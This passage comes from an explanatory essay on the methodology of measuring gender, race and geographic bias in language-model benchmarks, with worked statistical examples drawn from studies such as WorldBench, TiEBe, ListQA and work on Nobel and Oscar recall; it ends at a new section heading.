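With two options and an accuracy of 0.9, this gives:

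- correct answers: −0.9 × log₂ 0.9 = 0.137
- wrong answers: −0.1 × log₂ 0.1 = 0.332
- maximum entropy score: 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469

With two options, a model that is right 90% of the time can't score above about 0.47 for evenness on the same questions, and only a model that is right exactly half the time can score 1. With four options, the limit for a model that is right 90% of the time drops to 0.31. A model that is always right must score 0.

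The proof is sound, but it poses a dilemma only if we want both accuracy and evenness on the same question. We shouldn't want evenness on objective questions. Women in the United States live longer than men, and a model that said "men" half the time for balance would be wrong half the time. Huang and colleagues therefore judge objective questions by factuality and subjective ones by fairness. Because the two scores come from different questions, the limit doesn't apply, and a model can do well on both.

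OpenAI's GPT-4o came close to this on gender. On the objective questions, its factuality score was 95.6% and its entropy score was 3.1%. On the basic subjective questions, factuality fell to 54.4%, close to the 50% that guessing would produce, and entropy rose to 97.1%. It would be unfair to call the model extremely biased because of its low entropy on the objective questions, or ignorant because of its low factuality on the subjective ones.

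The answers were also somewhat less even in some versions of the subjective questions, which added context meant to trigger generalisations from what is typical of a group. With this context, GPT-4o's entropy score for race fell from 94.3% to 82.3%, and its factuality score rose from 29.7% to 47.1%. Neither change would have appeared in a study that used only the basic scenarios.

Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, made a similar distinction for places. They asked models to rate locations around the world from 0.0 to 9.9. For topics with a true value, such as infant mortality and population density, they compared the models' ranking of places with the real one. They defined bias as systematic error, such as ranking places in Africa and India too low for population density. For other topics, such as the attractiveness or morality of residents,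 they assumed there was no true value. They considered a model unbiased on these topics if it gave every place the same rating, gave random ratings or refused to answer.

Some models rated the residents of places with high infant survival as more moral and more intelligent, with rank correlations of up to 0.70 (1 would be a perfect match). A model's answers should track living conditions when the question is about infant mortality, but not when it is about morality.

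### Who decides which kind a question is

Using two standards is difficult because many questions don't clearly belong to either kind. In an example from Lan and colleagues, a man and a woman with equal qualifications have both passed an interview, and a user asks which of them is more likely to be hired. Their fair answer is that both should have an equal chance. But "more likely" can also be a question about how employers behave, and research on hiring might show that they favour one of the two. A model that accurately reported such a finding would fail the fairness test. It would help to ask separately who should get the job and who tends to get it, according to the evidence.

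Wang and colleagues distinguish benchmarks by whether they test facts, values or associations, because each kind needs its own interpretation and remedy. They tested ten models on 16,000 questions and found that existing methods for reducing bias could backfire when a model should treat groups differently.

Sorting the questions is still a value judgement. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) divides them according to whether demographic information about people should change the answer, should not, or could go either way. It describes these labels as "contestable normative claims", and the researchers did not release them with their data, so that nobody would take them for the truth. This makes the results harder to check. It would be more useful to publish the labels and let critics recalculate the score with their own.

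### Comparing questions with different numbers of options

Even when researchers agree on the standard, scores for two kinds of question may not be comparable. GPT-4o's factuality score on the objective questions was 95.6% for gender and 54.6% for race. (Huang and colleagues put the gender score at roughly 90% in their discussion, but their detailed results give the higher figure.) The gender questions had two options and the race questions had four (Asian, Black, Hispanic and white), so random guessing would score 50% on gender and 25% on race, on average. Lan and colleagues complain that multiple-choice tests give models credit for guessing.

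The usual correction rescales the score so that guessing earns 0 and a perfect result earns 1:

corrected score = (*a* − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

- Gender: (0.956 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.91
- Race: (0.546 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.39

If the gender score were 90%, its corrected value would be 0.80. Either way, the correction widens the gap, from 41 percentage points to 52, or from 35 to 41 with the rounded figure.

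Suppose that GPT-4o knew the answers to 91% of the gender questions and guessed the rest. If it knew the same share of the race answers, it would score 0.91 + 0.09 × 0.25, or about 93%, on the race questions. That is about 2 points below its gender score, so the number of options would explain only about 2 of the 41 points in the original gap.

This assumes that a model either recalls an answer or picks one at random, which is too simple. Finding the highest of four groups is harder than finding the higher of two, because the model has to compare the highest group correctly with three others. If it got each of those comparisons right 95.6% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would find the right group about 87% of the time (0.956³). Even with this allowance, a gap of over 30 points remains.

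Huang and colleagues suggest that race is harder because there are more categories and because organisations define them differently. That seems plausible, and some of the "errors" could then be disagreements about definitions. The benchmark is also small, with 30 distinct questions on gender and 36 on race, each asked three times. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large, but a few ambiguous questions could change the gap by several points.

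The gap shows that GPT-4o was less accurate on questions about racial statistics than on questions about gender statistics. It doesn't show that the model was less accurate about Black Americans than about white Americans, since every race question concerned all four groups. Testing that would require checking which group the model named when it was wrong.

### Words whose gender is a fact

Deciding which words to include in a gender test requires similar care. "Mother" and "sister" refer to women by definition, whereas "nurse" only suggests a woman to many people. In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) call the gender of the first two words factual and that of "nurse" stereotypical, and they built a benchmark of unfinished sentences that covers both kinds. A model should complete "The sister is nice, isn't" with "she". If it also prefers "she" after "The nurse is nice, isn't", it is relying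 on a stereotype. Applying the balance standard to both sentences would penalise the model for correctly preferring "she" in the first.

Veloso and Schütze used the benchmark to find out what happens to factual gender when someone tries to remove the stereotypes. They tested two small models, including Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and identified the neurons (individual computing units inside the model) that contributed most to its stereotyped predictions. They then switched off the top 50 by setting their output to zero. For Llama, the results were as follows:

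| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped sentences: model prefers the stereotyped gender | 78.75% | 52.5% |
| Factual sentences: model prefers the correct gender | 100% | about 90% |
| Factual sentences: average probability of the correct word | 91.5% | 79.9% |

A researcher who tested only the stereotyped sentences would have reported a clear success. Most of the improvement came from neutral words such as "they" and "person", which rose from 0% to 30% of the model's preferred answers. About half of the 10 points lost on the factual sentences also went to neutral words, which can still make an acceptable sentence. In the other half, 5.5% of all the factual sentences, the model now preferred the wrong gender.

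Stereotypes and factual knowledge about gender overlap inside the model. Veloso and Schütze also looked for circuits, the sets of internal connections that a model needs for a particular task. In Llama, the circuit for predicting gender from a stereotype was enough to reproduce the model's full performance at predicting gender from a pronoun such as "she". These results don't prove that reducing stereotypes always damages knowledge, because switching off neurons is a crude method and other researchers have developed techniques meant to spare factual gender. But they are a good reason to test both stereotypes and factual knowledge before and after any attempt to reduce stereotypes.

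The boundary between the two categories isn't always obvious either. Veloso and Schütze count names as factual, so a model should call Mary "she", although they acknowledge that inferring gender from a name can be inaccurate. Moving names to the other category would reclassify many correct answers as stereotyped, even if the model stayed the same.

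## Choosing facts about places

Researchers who aim for equal accuracy across regions still have to choose which facts to test. Some ask the same question about every country, such as its unemployment rate. Others ask about each country's own notable events, perhaps an election in Colombia and a flood in Germany.

Asking the same questions about every country keeps the wording, answer type and number of questions constant, but the true answers still vary, and some are easier to guess than others. Country-specific questions are probably closer to what people in each country would ask, but their topics, difficulty and usually their number vary by country. The choice affects the size of the gap between regions and sometimes which region scores lowest.

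### The same questions for every country

Moayeri and colleagues took the first approach. Their twenty models all date from 2023, so the scores are out of date, but researchers still use the design. The eleven statistics include unemployment, population, carbon dioxide emissions per person, access to electricity and maternal mortality. The average error was larger for Sub-Saharan Africa (0.461) than for North America (0.316), and it rose steadily as income fell, from 0.346 for high-income countries to 0.480 for low-income ones. The fifteen countries with the largest errors were all low-income, while thirteen of the fifteen with the smallest were European.

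These averages give every country the same weight. The World Bank's North America includes only the United States, Canada and Bermuda, so the figure of 0.316 comes from at most 33 questions per model, a third of them about Bermuda, which has about 64,000 people. Bermuda was an outlier that raised the region's average error. Medians, which outliers hardly affect, show a wider gap. Across the nineteen models other than GPT-4, the mean error for Sub-Saharan Africa was about 1.5 times that for North America (0.475 against 0.325), but the median was 2.4 times as high (0.462 against 0.190).

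Comparing real regions with random groups of countries shows that the errors cluster by region, but not why. If the scoring favored rich countries, the errors would also differ more between regions than between random groups. The random groups should be the same sizes as the real regions, because an average over three countries varies much more by chance than an average over forty.

Leaving out answers with no usable number, including refusals, does little harm if they are equally common for every region. Suppose instead that a model answers 95 of 100 questions about region X, with an average error of 0.30, and 80 of 100 about region Y, with an average error of 0.45. The reported gap is 0.15. If each missing answer counted as an error of 1, the averages would be 0.335 and 0.56, and the gap would be 0.225.

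### Does the error formula favour rich countries?

The error formula can be rewritten to show what it rewards:

|*a* − *b*| / max(*a*, *b*) = 1 − min(*a*, *b*) / max(*a*, *b*)

The score depends only on the ratio between the model's answer and the true value, so an answer that is double or half the true value scores 0.5. This lets researchers average scores for populations in the millions with scores for percentages below ten. But a model can also score well without any knowledge of the facts if its usual answer happens to be close to the true value.

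Electricity access is the clearest case. In nearly every rich country the true figure is 100%, so a model that always answers "100%" gets those countries exactly right. For a country where 20% of people have electricity, the same answer has an error of 0.80. The table shows how such a model, which gives one fixed answer per statistic, would do on four statistics for two invented countries:

| Statistic | Fixed answer | Rich country: true value | Error | Poor country: true value | Error |
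|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity access (%) | 100 | 100 | 0.00 | 20 | 0.80 |
| CO₂ per person (tonnes) | 4 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| Renewable share of energy (%) | 40 | 20 | 0.50 | 80 | 0.50 |
| Maternal deaths per 100,000 births | 100 | 6 | 0.94 | 600 | 0.83 |
| Average | | | 0.49 | | 0.77 |

The model has no knowledge of either country, yet the gap is 0.29 (before rounding), twice the real gap between North America and Sub-Saharan Africa. If its fixed answer for carbon dioxide were 1 tonne instead of 4, the gap would be 0.15. So the formula favours countries whose figures are closest to the model's default answer, not rich countries in general. For electricity, the obvious default is the rich countries' figure.

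The results for individual statistics suggest that electricity access was not the main problem, since the best model's error on it was only 5.8%, among the lower ones. Moayeri and colleagues name carbon dioxide emissions, renewable energy and unemployment as the statistics that seemed to drive the gaps. They also correlated countries' errors with the values of each statistic. Errors tended to be larger where fewer people had electricity (a correlation of −0.35), as they would be if a model always answered 100%. But errors also tended to be larger where maternal mortality was high (0.38), even though the formula penalizes small differences more heavily when rates are low, as they are in rich countries. For example, answering 12 deaths per 100,000 births when the true figure is 6 counts as a 50% error.

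Both correlations could still arise if the models defaulted to values from a rich country, and the prompt's worked example, Switzerland, supplied such values. Replacing Switzerland with Mali roughly halved the gap between North America and Sub-Saharan Africa and changed the ranking. Sub-Saharan Africa's average error fell from 0.515 to 0.466, and the Middle East and North Africa had the highest error instead, at 0.482. Errors were still higher for low-income countries than for high-income ones, but the difference fell from 0.155 to 0.067. At least some of the original gap therefore seems to reflect the defaults the models used when they couldn't recall the answer.

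To separate a model's knowledge from what simple guessing can achieve, researchers could score two programs, one that gives the world median for every country and another that repeats the example country's figure. They could then report how much better the model does than each program in every region. On electricity access, a model that scored perfectly for Europe would get little credit, because the programs would do almost as well.

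### When the model can look things up

Moayeri and colleagues tested only one model both with and without web search, and searching cut its gap between income groups to about what would appear if countries were grouped at random. However, World Bank statistics are easy to find by searching, because the answers for Malawi and Germany are in the same online table.

Havaldar and Santus (2026), in *When RAG Fails to Equalize*, found a less complete improvement for companies. They asked six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, multiple-choice questions about the same four facts (headquarters, founding year, industry and key people) for 2,135 companies in 15 stock indices, from the S&P 500 to Ghana's. The models answered first from memory and then with the opening paragraph of the company's Wikipedia article. The paragraph raised accuracy and narrowed the gaps between markets, but markets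 where a model had done well from memory tended to stay ahead. The differences between indices also remained after the researchers allowed for company size.

Some of the remaining gap may come from the paragraphs given to the models. Havaldar and Santus removed questions about headquarters, founding years and people if the paragraph didn't contain the answer. They kept every question about industry because they assumed that any opening paragraph would contain some information about it. If the articles on Ghanaian companies are vaguer, the models had less information to answer from. Even so, the study gives reason not to assume that search closes every regional gap because it closed one.

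### Each country's own events

Almeida, Bonás and colleagues (2025), in *TiEBe*, took the second approach. They started from Wikipedia's lists of each country's notable events by year, covering 2015 to April 2025 for 22 countries, plus a "World" category for events of international importance. The countries are mostly the three most populous in each part of the world. For each event, they collected the news articles that Wikipedia cited and had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, write questions and answers from them. This gave 17,370 questions in English, which they put to nine models.

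The number of questions TiEBe has about a country depends on how much Wikipedia's editors have written and how many of the cited articles are still online. The United Kingdom has 4,242 questions and the United States 3,228, but Nigeria has 248, the Democratic Republic of the Congo 144 and Papua New Guinea 59. Nigeria and the United Kingdom count equally in WorldBench, but the United Kingdom and the United States together supply 43% of TiEBe's English questions, so an average over all its questions would show little about a country like Nigeria. Comparing countries' separate scores makes more sense.

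DeepSeek-V3 also served as the model judge. The researchers checked its judgments by marking 200 answers by hand. They accepted 58.5% and DeepSeek accepted 53.0%, and the two disagreed on 23 answers (11.5%). DeepSeek must therefore have rejected 17 answers that the researchers accepted, and accepted 6 that they rejected. A judge that is equally strict everywhere lowers every country's score and has little effect on the gaps between countries. But 200 answers is an average of fewer than nine per region, which is far too few to show whether DeepSeek was stricter about some regions than others, such as about Ethiopian names than American ones.

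Accuracy rose with a country's total economic output. For events before 2023, accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.73 with gross domestic product and 0.15 with population. Moayeri and colleagues found almost no relation between error and total output, but a clearer one between error and output per worker. The results may differ because the world's press follows events in large economies closely, whereas every country's statistics appear in the same tables.

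Almeida and colleagues then had DeepSeek translate the questions for the 16 countries where English isn't the main language. For ten of these countries, average accuracy changed by less than three percentage points. It fell sharply in Amharic, for Ethiopia, and in Tok Pisin, for Papua New Guinea, although part of the Tok Pisin fall may be due to poor machine translation. Lower accuracy also didn't always reflect a loss of knowledge. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B had the largest fall, largely because it declined to answer more often.

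The language of the questions also affects how strongly accuracy seems to correlate with development. The abstract reports a correlation of more than 0.7 with indicators such as the United Nations' Human Development Index, which holds for questions in national languages (0.79) but not for those in English (0.52).

### Twelve countries or nine

Across all events, 12 of the 22 countries trailed the United States by at least 20 percentage points, but only 9 did on events before 2023. Leaving out the later events lowers the share from 55% to 41% without any change in the models' answers. If we exclude the United States, which can't trail itself, the shares are 57% and 43%.

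The difference comes from the models' training cutoffs, the dates after which they have seen no text. These ranged from 2023 to August 2024, so no model could have known about the latest events. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) makes the general point that questions about years after the cutoff don't measure geographic bias. Such questions harm the comparison because the proportion of recent events varies by country. Events from 2023 to 2025 make up 31% of the questions for the United States and 81% of those for Germany.

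To see how much this could matter, suppose a model correctly answers 70% of questions about events before 2023 and 30% of those about later events, whatever the country:

- United States: 0.69 × 70 + 0.31 × 30 = 57.6%
- Germany: 0.19 × 70 + 0.81 × 30 = 37.6%

Germany would trail by 20 points even though the model knew both countries equally well. The same effect distorts comparisons between models. GPT-4.1 beat GPT-4o by 14 points on all events, but by only 2 points on those before 2023.

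The earlier events are therefore the better basis for comparison, but some countries have very few of them. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has 31 questions in English and Papua New Guinea has 34, so one answer moves either country's score by about three points. That could easily push a country across a 20-point threshold, but it couldn't explain the largest gap, which was still 40 points after the researchers removed the later events.

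### Hard questions or unfamiliar countries

Even when events are from the same years, a gap in accuracy between countries reflects both how well the models know each country and how hard its questions are. The winner of a presidential election is easier to recall than the death toll of a landslide. If one country's list contains more elections and another's more landslides, the second country will score lower even if the models know both equally well.

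The bias could make the reported gap in knowledge too small or too large. Wikipedia's pages list 4,466 events for the United Kingdom and 65 for Papua New Guinea. The British list must include many minor events, so the British questions may well be harder, and the true gap may be larger than the reported one. However, a question drawn from a single local news report may concern a detail that hardly anyone outside the country wrote about.

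To make questions about different countries more equal in difficulty, researchers could compare only events of the same kind, such as national elections, or match events by prominence. They could also ask people in each country to answer the questions about their own country. If Nigerians find the Nigerian questions as easy as Americans find the American ones, a gap in the model's scores is more likely to reflect a gap in its knowledge. Geographic databases also describe rich cities best, so *MultiGlobeQA* (2026) samples places according to income and density. This makes the coverage more even but doesn't make the questions equally hard.

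Identical wording doesn't guarantee equal difficulty either. In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) asked the same 100 questions about official statistics for Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, and they argue that differences between countries therefore can't come from the questions. But 81 of the Nigerian answers come from one health survey report, whose figures are probably much less widely quoted than British or American census results. Whether to correct for this difference depends on the purpose. A Nigerian health worker who needs the figure gets a wrong answer whatever the cause, so the uncorrected gap is the right measure of how well the model serves people. But it is a poor measure of whether the model treats equally well-documented facts differently.

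### How the ranking of regions changes

*ListQA*, whose answers are lists, also uses different questions for each country, but human annotators chose them. They looked for Wikipedia tables about popular subjects, such as sport, films and politics, and wrote questions that the tables could answer. The results only partly agree with those of the other two benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Questions | Best results | Latin America | Worst results |
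|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moayeri and colleagues | The same eleven statistics for every country | North America, then Europe and Central Asia | Third of seven regions | Sub-Saharan Africa |
| Almeida and colleagues | Events from each country's year pages | Mostly countries with large economies | No regional average | Countries such as the Democratic Republic of the Congo |
| *ListQA* | Wikipedia tables chosen by annotators | South America and North America | Among the best | Africa and Asia |

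South America's high rank in *ListQA* is based on only 180 of the 9,045 questions. Of these, 120 are about Brazil and three are about Bolivia, so the rank doesn't show that models are especially accurate about the continent as a whole. *WorldBench* gives the two countries equal weight. The *ListQA* annotators preferred popular subjects, so they may also have written questions about Brazil's best-known films and athletes.

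Coverage of the other continents is just as uneven. North America accounts for 78% of the questions, nearly all of them about the United States. Of the 285 African questions, 240 are about South Africa and Egypt, and only three are about Nigeria, the continent's most populous country. If models do badly even on two of the most written-about countries in Africa, they may well do worse on the rest. In *ListQA*, the poor results for Asia came mainly from questions about Japan, China, India, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates. Models also did badly on East Asia and the Pacific in *WorldBench*, but much of that result came from the small island states of the Pacific. The two results largely concern different countries, so they confirm each other less than they seem to.

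All three benchmarks put African countries at or near the bottom, but not every set of questions gives that result. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), the small open model Velvet-14B answered 66% of the trivia questions about Africa correctly, compared with 62% for North America and 59% for Europe. There were 4,288 questions about Europe and 341 about Africa. Quiz writers who write only a few questions about Africa may choose the most famous facts, while thousands of questions about Europe have to include some obscure ones.

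Afolabi and colleagues show how much such choices can matter. They built a second set of 6,689 questions covering all 54 African countries and gave it to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The results were as follows:

| Kind of fact | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Culture | 689 | 95.8% |
| Politics | 642 | 97.7% |
| Statistics | 5,358 | 26.0% |
| All questions | 6,689 | 40.1% |

The overall score of 40.1% is low mainly because four in five questions are about statistics. Giving each kind of fact equal weight would raise the score to 73.2%. The model would score very high on a benchmark made only of questions about African capitals, leaders and landmarks.

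Even the word "culture" can cover very different facts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which models answered 79% of questions about everyday American culture correctly, but only 12% of those about Ethiopian culture. That study used different models and questions from those of Afolabi and colleagues, so the two results don't contradict each other. For example, a model may correctly answer questions about a country's landmarks but not about what people there eat for breakfast.

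Models do poorly on numerical questions everywhere, so the 26% for statistics doesn't by itself show a bias against Africa. Afolabi and colleagues cite a test on American counties in which models scored 56.8% on narrative questions and less than 15.5% on numerical ones. To measure a regional gap, a study needs to use the same kinds of fact for each region and, ideally, report the gap for each kind separately.

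### Whether the gaps have narrowed

Nobody appears to have rerun *WorldBench* or TiEBe on the models of 2026, so there is no direct measure of progress since 2023 or 2025. Newer benchmarks show that large gaps remain, at least for some kinds of fact. *ListQA* tested models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found a similar ranking of continents across model families and sizes.

Afolabi and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. In English, the models averaged about 50% on the British and American statistics and 20% on the Nigerian ones. The three strongest scored between 66% and 79% on Britain and America but only 28% or 29% on Nigeria, a gap of at least 37 points. The overall averages imply a gap of between 17 and 25 points for the other five. The stronger models score higher on all three countries, but most of the improvement is on Britain and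 America. Both groups of models are right two to three times as often about Britain and America as about Nigeria, so the relative gap is much the same.

The researchers argue that outdated training text doesn't explain the Nigerian result, because models did no better on the 2006 census than on the 2024 survey. Only three questions concern that census, so this is weak evidence. They suggest, more convincingly, that official figures often appear in tables inside PDF reports, while models learn mostly from ordinary prose. If so, larger models trained on the same kind of text may not close the gap.

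Evidence on everyday norms, which are not facts in quite the same sense, also shows little change. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) measured how closely models' ratings matched those of people in different societies. The correlation for GPT-5 was 0.89 in Western societies, 0.88 in Latin America and 0.78 in Africa. For GPT-5.4, it was 0.86, 0.86 and 0.76. The two models ran with different reasoning settings, so the small drop doesn't mean that the newer one is worse. The size of the regional gap also depends on how error is measured. GPT-5.4's average error was almost the same for the West and Africa (0.93 and 0.94), but correcting for overall offset changed the figures to 0.66 and 0.81.

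Models with web search do much better overall, but regional differences remain. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested chatbots on recent regional news over 14 days. Gemini 3 Flash answered 98.0% of the Russian questions and 90.0% of the Hindi ones correctly, and GPT-5's gap between its best and worst regions was 13.1 points. Every model scored lowest on the Hindi questions. Each region had its own news and its own language, so the test can't separate knowledge of India from ability in Hindi.

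## Choosing facts about people: gender, race and fame

Researchers have no complete list of the people a model should know about, as they do for countries, so they use partial lists, such as prize winners or authors, each with its own mix of famous and obscure people. They also have to assign each person a gender or race, which can't simply be looked up the way a country's region can, and they usually do this without asking the person. Both the choice of list and the way people are categorized can create, hide or reverse a gap between groups.

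### Three lists, and a gap that changes direction

Rhue, Goethals and Sundararajan (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs for Gender Disparities in Notable Persons*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on three lists. They asked the models who won each Nobel Prize from 1901 to 2022, who won the Oscars for Best Actor and Best Actress from 1929 to 2022, and who founded each start-up on a *Forbes* list. Both models are now outdated, but the study is a good example of how much the results depend on the choice of list.

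The researchers put every question to each model five times at each of three temperatures. Temperature is a setting that controls randomness: at 0 a model nearly always gives its most probable answer, and at 1 its answers vary more. They counted correct answers, wrong names and declined answers separately, and combined the last two into a miss rate:

miss rate = 1 − recall = share of wrong names + share of declined answers

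At temperature 0, the miss rates were as follows:

| List | Model | Women missed | Men missed | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscar winners | GPT-3.5 | 37.5% | 29.2% | +8.3 |
| Oscar winners | GPT-4 | 3.1% | 2.3% | +0.8 |
| Nobel laureates | GPT-3.5 | 24.1% | 35.2% | −11.1 |
| Nobel laureates | GPT-4 | 2.0% | 4.3% | −2.3 |
| Company founders | GPT-3.5 | 94.0% | 95.0% | −1.0 |
| Company founders | GPT-4 | 60.9% | 65.8% | −4.9 |

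At all three temperatures, GPT-3.5 missed women more often than men among Oscar winners and less often among Nobel laureates. A study would therefore have reported a bias against women if it used only the Oscars, and against men if it used only the Nobel Prizes. Among the founders, GPT-3.5 recalled 6.0% of the women and 5.0% of the men, too few for a large gap. GPT-4 recalled 39.1% and 34.2%, a gap nearly five times as large in percentage points but similar in relative terms.

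Some of these gaps may be due to chance. Rhue and colleagues report a p-value of 0.007 for GPT-3.5's Oscar gap, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large less than 1% of the time. A standard test gives that value if each of the five runs counts as a separate result, or about 470 results per gender. But at temperature 0 the model gives much the same answer every time, so asking about each of the 94 actresses five times instead of once adds little information. If each winner counts once, the p-value is about 0.2. The Nobel gap is larger and probably remains statistically significant after this correction at the two higher temperatures, though it is based on only a little over 40 women.

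About one question accounts for GPT-4's Oscar gap between actors and actresses. The model mostly declined to name the Best Actress of 2022 but nearly always named the Best Actor, and one actress out of 94 makes a difference of 1.1 percentage points.

Rhue and colleagues suggest that the models recalled the more prominent group better. On average, female laureates had 3.6 times as many Google search results as male ones, while female Oscar winners had 17% fewer than male ones. Their explanation is plausible, but a few extremely famous women, such as Marie Curie, could account for much of the difference among laureates. The researchers also didn't test the explanation by comparing men and women with similar search counts.

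The miss rate also doesn't measure whom a model names instead of the correct person. In law and policy, women made up more than half of the founders but only about 20% of the names the models gave. For the Nobel Prizes, by contrast, about 15% of GPT-4's wrong names were female, compared with about 5% of the actual laureates. But in physics Marie Curie was the only woman it wrongly named, so a high share of female names doesn't show that a model can produce the names of many different women.

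### Matching surnames and guessing gender

Two details of the method could have shifted these results. First, an answer counted as correct if its surname matched the winner's. Marie Curie shared the 1903 physics prize with her husband Pierre, so a model that named only Pierre would be marked correct for Marie.

Matching by surname can affect a larger share of the women than of the men. At least three women (Marie Curie, Gerty Cori and May-Britt Moser) won a science prize together with a husband of the same surname. They make up about 7% of the women on the list, while their husbands make up well under 1% of the men. If GPT-3.5 had named only the husband in all three cases, the women's miss rate would be about 7 points too low, more than half of the 11-point gap. It probably did better than that, at least for Marie Curie. Human annotators checked the matching, but Rhue and colleagues don't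 report how often it was wrong. Matching full names, or the identifiers that Wikidata gives to each person, would avoid the problem.

The researchers took the gender of laureates and actors from historical records, but they guessed the gender of founders from first names. They used a US Social Security Administration file that gives the share of people with each name who were born male, and they marked names missing from the file as "unknown". The file is less useful for names that are rare in the United States or that both men and women use. For example, "Kiran", which both men and women use in India, was among the names the models most often gave for founders in venture capital.

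### Adjusting for fame

If prominence affects recall, we can ask what the gap would be between men and women who are equally prominent. Suppose that a model recalls 90% of famous people and 40% of obscure ones, whatever their gender, and that a benchmark covers 100 men and 100 women:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Famous | 70 | 30 |
| Obscure | 30 | 70 |
| Famous people recalled | 63 (90%) | 27 (90%) |
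| Obscure people recalled | 12 (40%) | 28 (40%) |
| All people recalled | 75% | 55% |

The overall gap is 20 points, but there is no gap among famous people or among obscure people. To adjust for fame, a researcher can compare men and women within each level of fame, pair men and women who are equally famous, or reweight the results so that both groups have the same mix of fame levels. If each group were half famous and half obscure, the model would score 65% for both.

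Adjusting for fame can also reveal a gap that doesn't show in the raw figures. Suppose instead that 70 of the women and 30 of the men are famous, and that the model does 5 points worse on women at each level of fame (85% and 35%). It would then recall 70% of the women and 55% of the men, so women would seem to have a 15-point advantage even though the model is worse on them at both levels. There could be a similar hidden gap in the Nobel results.

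The argument for adjusting is that it isolates how the model treats the two groups. A raw gap depends on who is on the list, so the same model can look biased against women on one list and against men on another. The adjusted gap is also more useful to a developer. If it is zero, the developer needs to add text about the people the model misses, and there is no separate problem with how the model handles women's names.

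Adjusting for fame can hide bias, because fame depends partly on whom journalists and encyclopaedia editors choose to write about. If they have neglected women, the adjustment removes the effect of that neglect from the result. And if a woman has to accomplish more than a man to get the same coverage, comparing people of equal fame means comparing more accomplished women with less accomplished men. Using a list of Nobel laureates instead holds achievement roughly constant and lets fame vary.

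Both figures are worth reporting because their difference is the part of the gap that arises through differences in fame, which is all 20 points in the first example.

An inaccurate measure of fame weakens the adjustment, though. Suppose search counts put 20% of both the men and the women in the first example in the wrong category. The "famous" men would then be 56 who are famous and 6 who are not, and the model would recall 85.2% of them. The "famous" women would be 24 who are famous and 14 who are not, and it would recall 71.6% of them. The gap would be 13.6 points, both in this group and among the supposedly obscure. This is two thirds of the original gap, and a researcher could easily mistake it for unequal treatment by the model.

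### Authors matched by fame

*Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (Berman, Chang and colleagues, 2026) builds this adjustment into its benchmark, in which models must name the author of a quotation. One of its two sets contains 7,964 quotations by 2,968 authors, divided equally among Black women, Black men, White women and White men. The other contains 7,656 quotations by Asian, Black, Latino and White authors, without regard to gender.

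To match the authors, the researchers started with the smallest group in each set (Black women and Latino authors) and looked for people in the other groups with a similar number of Google results. In the first set, the typical author had about 107,000 results, and the group averages differed by less than half a percent on a logarithmic scale. Individual matches were less close, with result counts usually within a factor of two of each other.

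Even the strongest models, GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, named the right author for only about 25% to 27% of the quotations in the first set. All eleven models did better on White authors, and on White men in particular. When asked about the context of a quotation, they also left the author out less often if the author was White.

This is the best available evidence that fame doesn't explain the whole gap, but it is not conclusive, because the number of search results for a name is only a rough guide to how often a model has seen a particular quotation next to that name. Two authors can be equally prominent while people quote one of them far more. Fame, race and gender were all very uneven in the collection that Berman and colleagues drew from, and in those conditions a rough measure of fame leaves part of the original gap in place. They ran checks on their use of search counts, but matching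 the quotations themselves by how often they appear online would also help.

The matching also limits the result to selected authors. To find matches for the Black women in the collection, the researchers had to leave out many White men, presumably including some of the most famous. The gap a user would find in a random sample of quotations could therefore be quite different.

### Whose facts are available

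Most questions about people come directly or indirectly from Wikipedia or Wikidata, which both contain far more men than women. *FactNet* (Shen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) links 1.7 billion Wikidata statements to passages in 316 language editions of Wikipedia. Of its human subjects with a gender entry, 77% are male, 22% are female and 1% are other or unknown. Kronk found a higher share of women, about 29%, in Wikidata as a whole.

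Researchers can build a balanced benchmark from a skewed source by drawing equal numbers of men and women, but they still have to decide how to choose them. If they take the 500 best-known people of each gender, the women will probably be less well known than the men. If they choose at random, the two groups will differ in occupation. Kronk reports that women account for 0.60% of the baseball players in Wikidata, 11.20% of the physicists, 81.40% of the nurses and 98.44% of the beauty pageant contestants. A gap in results between randomly chosen men and women may therefore be partly due to differences between facts about sports and facts about pageants. Opera singers would make a better comparison, as 50.15% of them are women.

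Most builders of general benchmarks have not tried to correct the skew. Kraft, Simon and Schimmler (2025), in *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks*, read the papers behind 30 widely used benchmarks and analysed the contents of 20 of them. Of the 29 papers whose benchmarks used human annotators, 17 gave no information about the annotators, and none gave their age, gender or ethnicity. Kraft and colleagues found that only WinoGrande's builders reported measures to address how their benchmark represents social groups.

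The researchers then looked up the people and places in the questions in Wikidata. All the benchmarks based on Wikipedia had many more men than women. Questions where gender was irrelevant also had many more men. In CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday reasoning, 179 questions contained "he", "man" or "his", and 49 contained "she", "woman", "her" or "hers". Christianity or Catholicism was among the three most common religions in 14 of the 15 benchmarks with enough data.

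Some other results are harder to interpret. Kraft and colleagues found 787 gender entries in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and reported that the men's most common occupations included several in sport while the women's were mostly in entertainment. The characters in these problems are largely invented, so the software that linked names to Wikidata probably matched many of them to real people with similar names. If so, the occupations reflect Wikidata rather than the maths problems.

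If a benchmark has too few questions about women, a model could do worse on them with little effect on its overall score, as with the few African questions in *ListQA*. The shortage alone is not evidence that the model does worse.

### Race and ethnicity: a thin record

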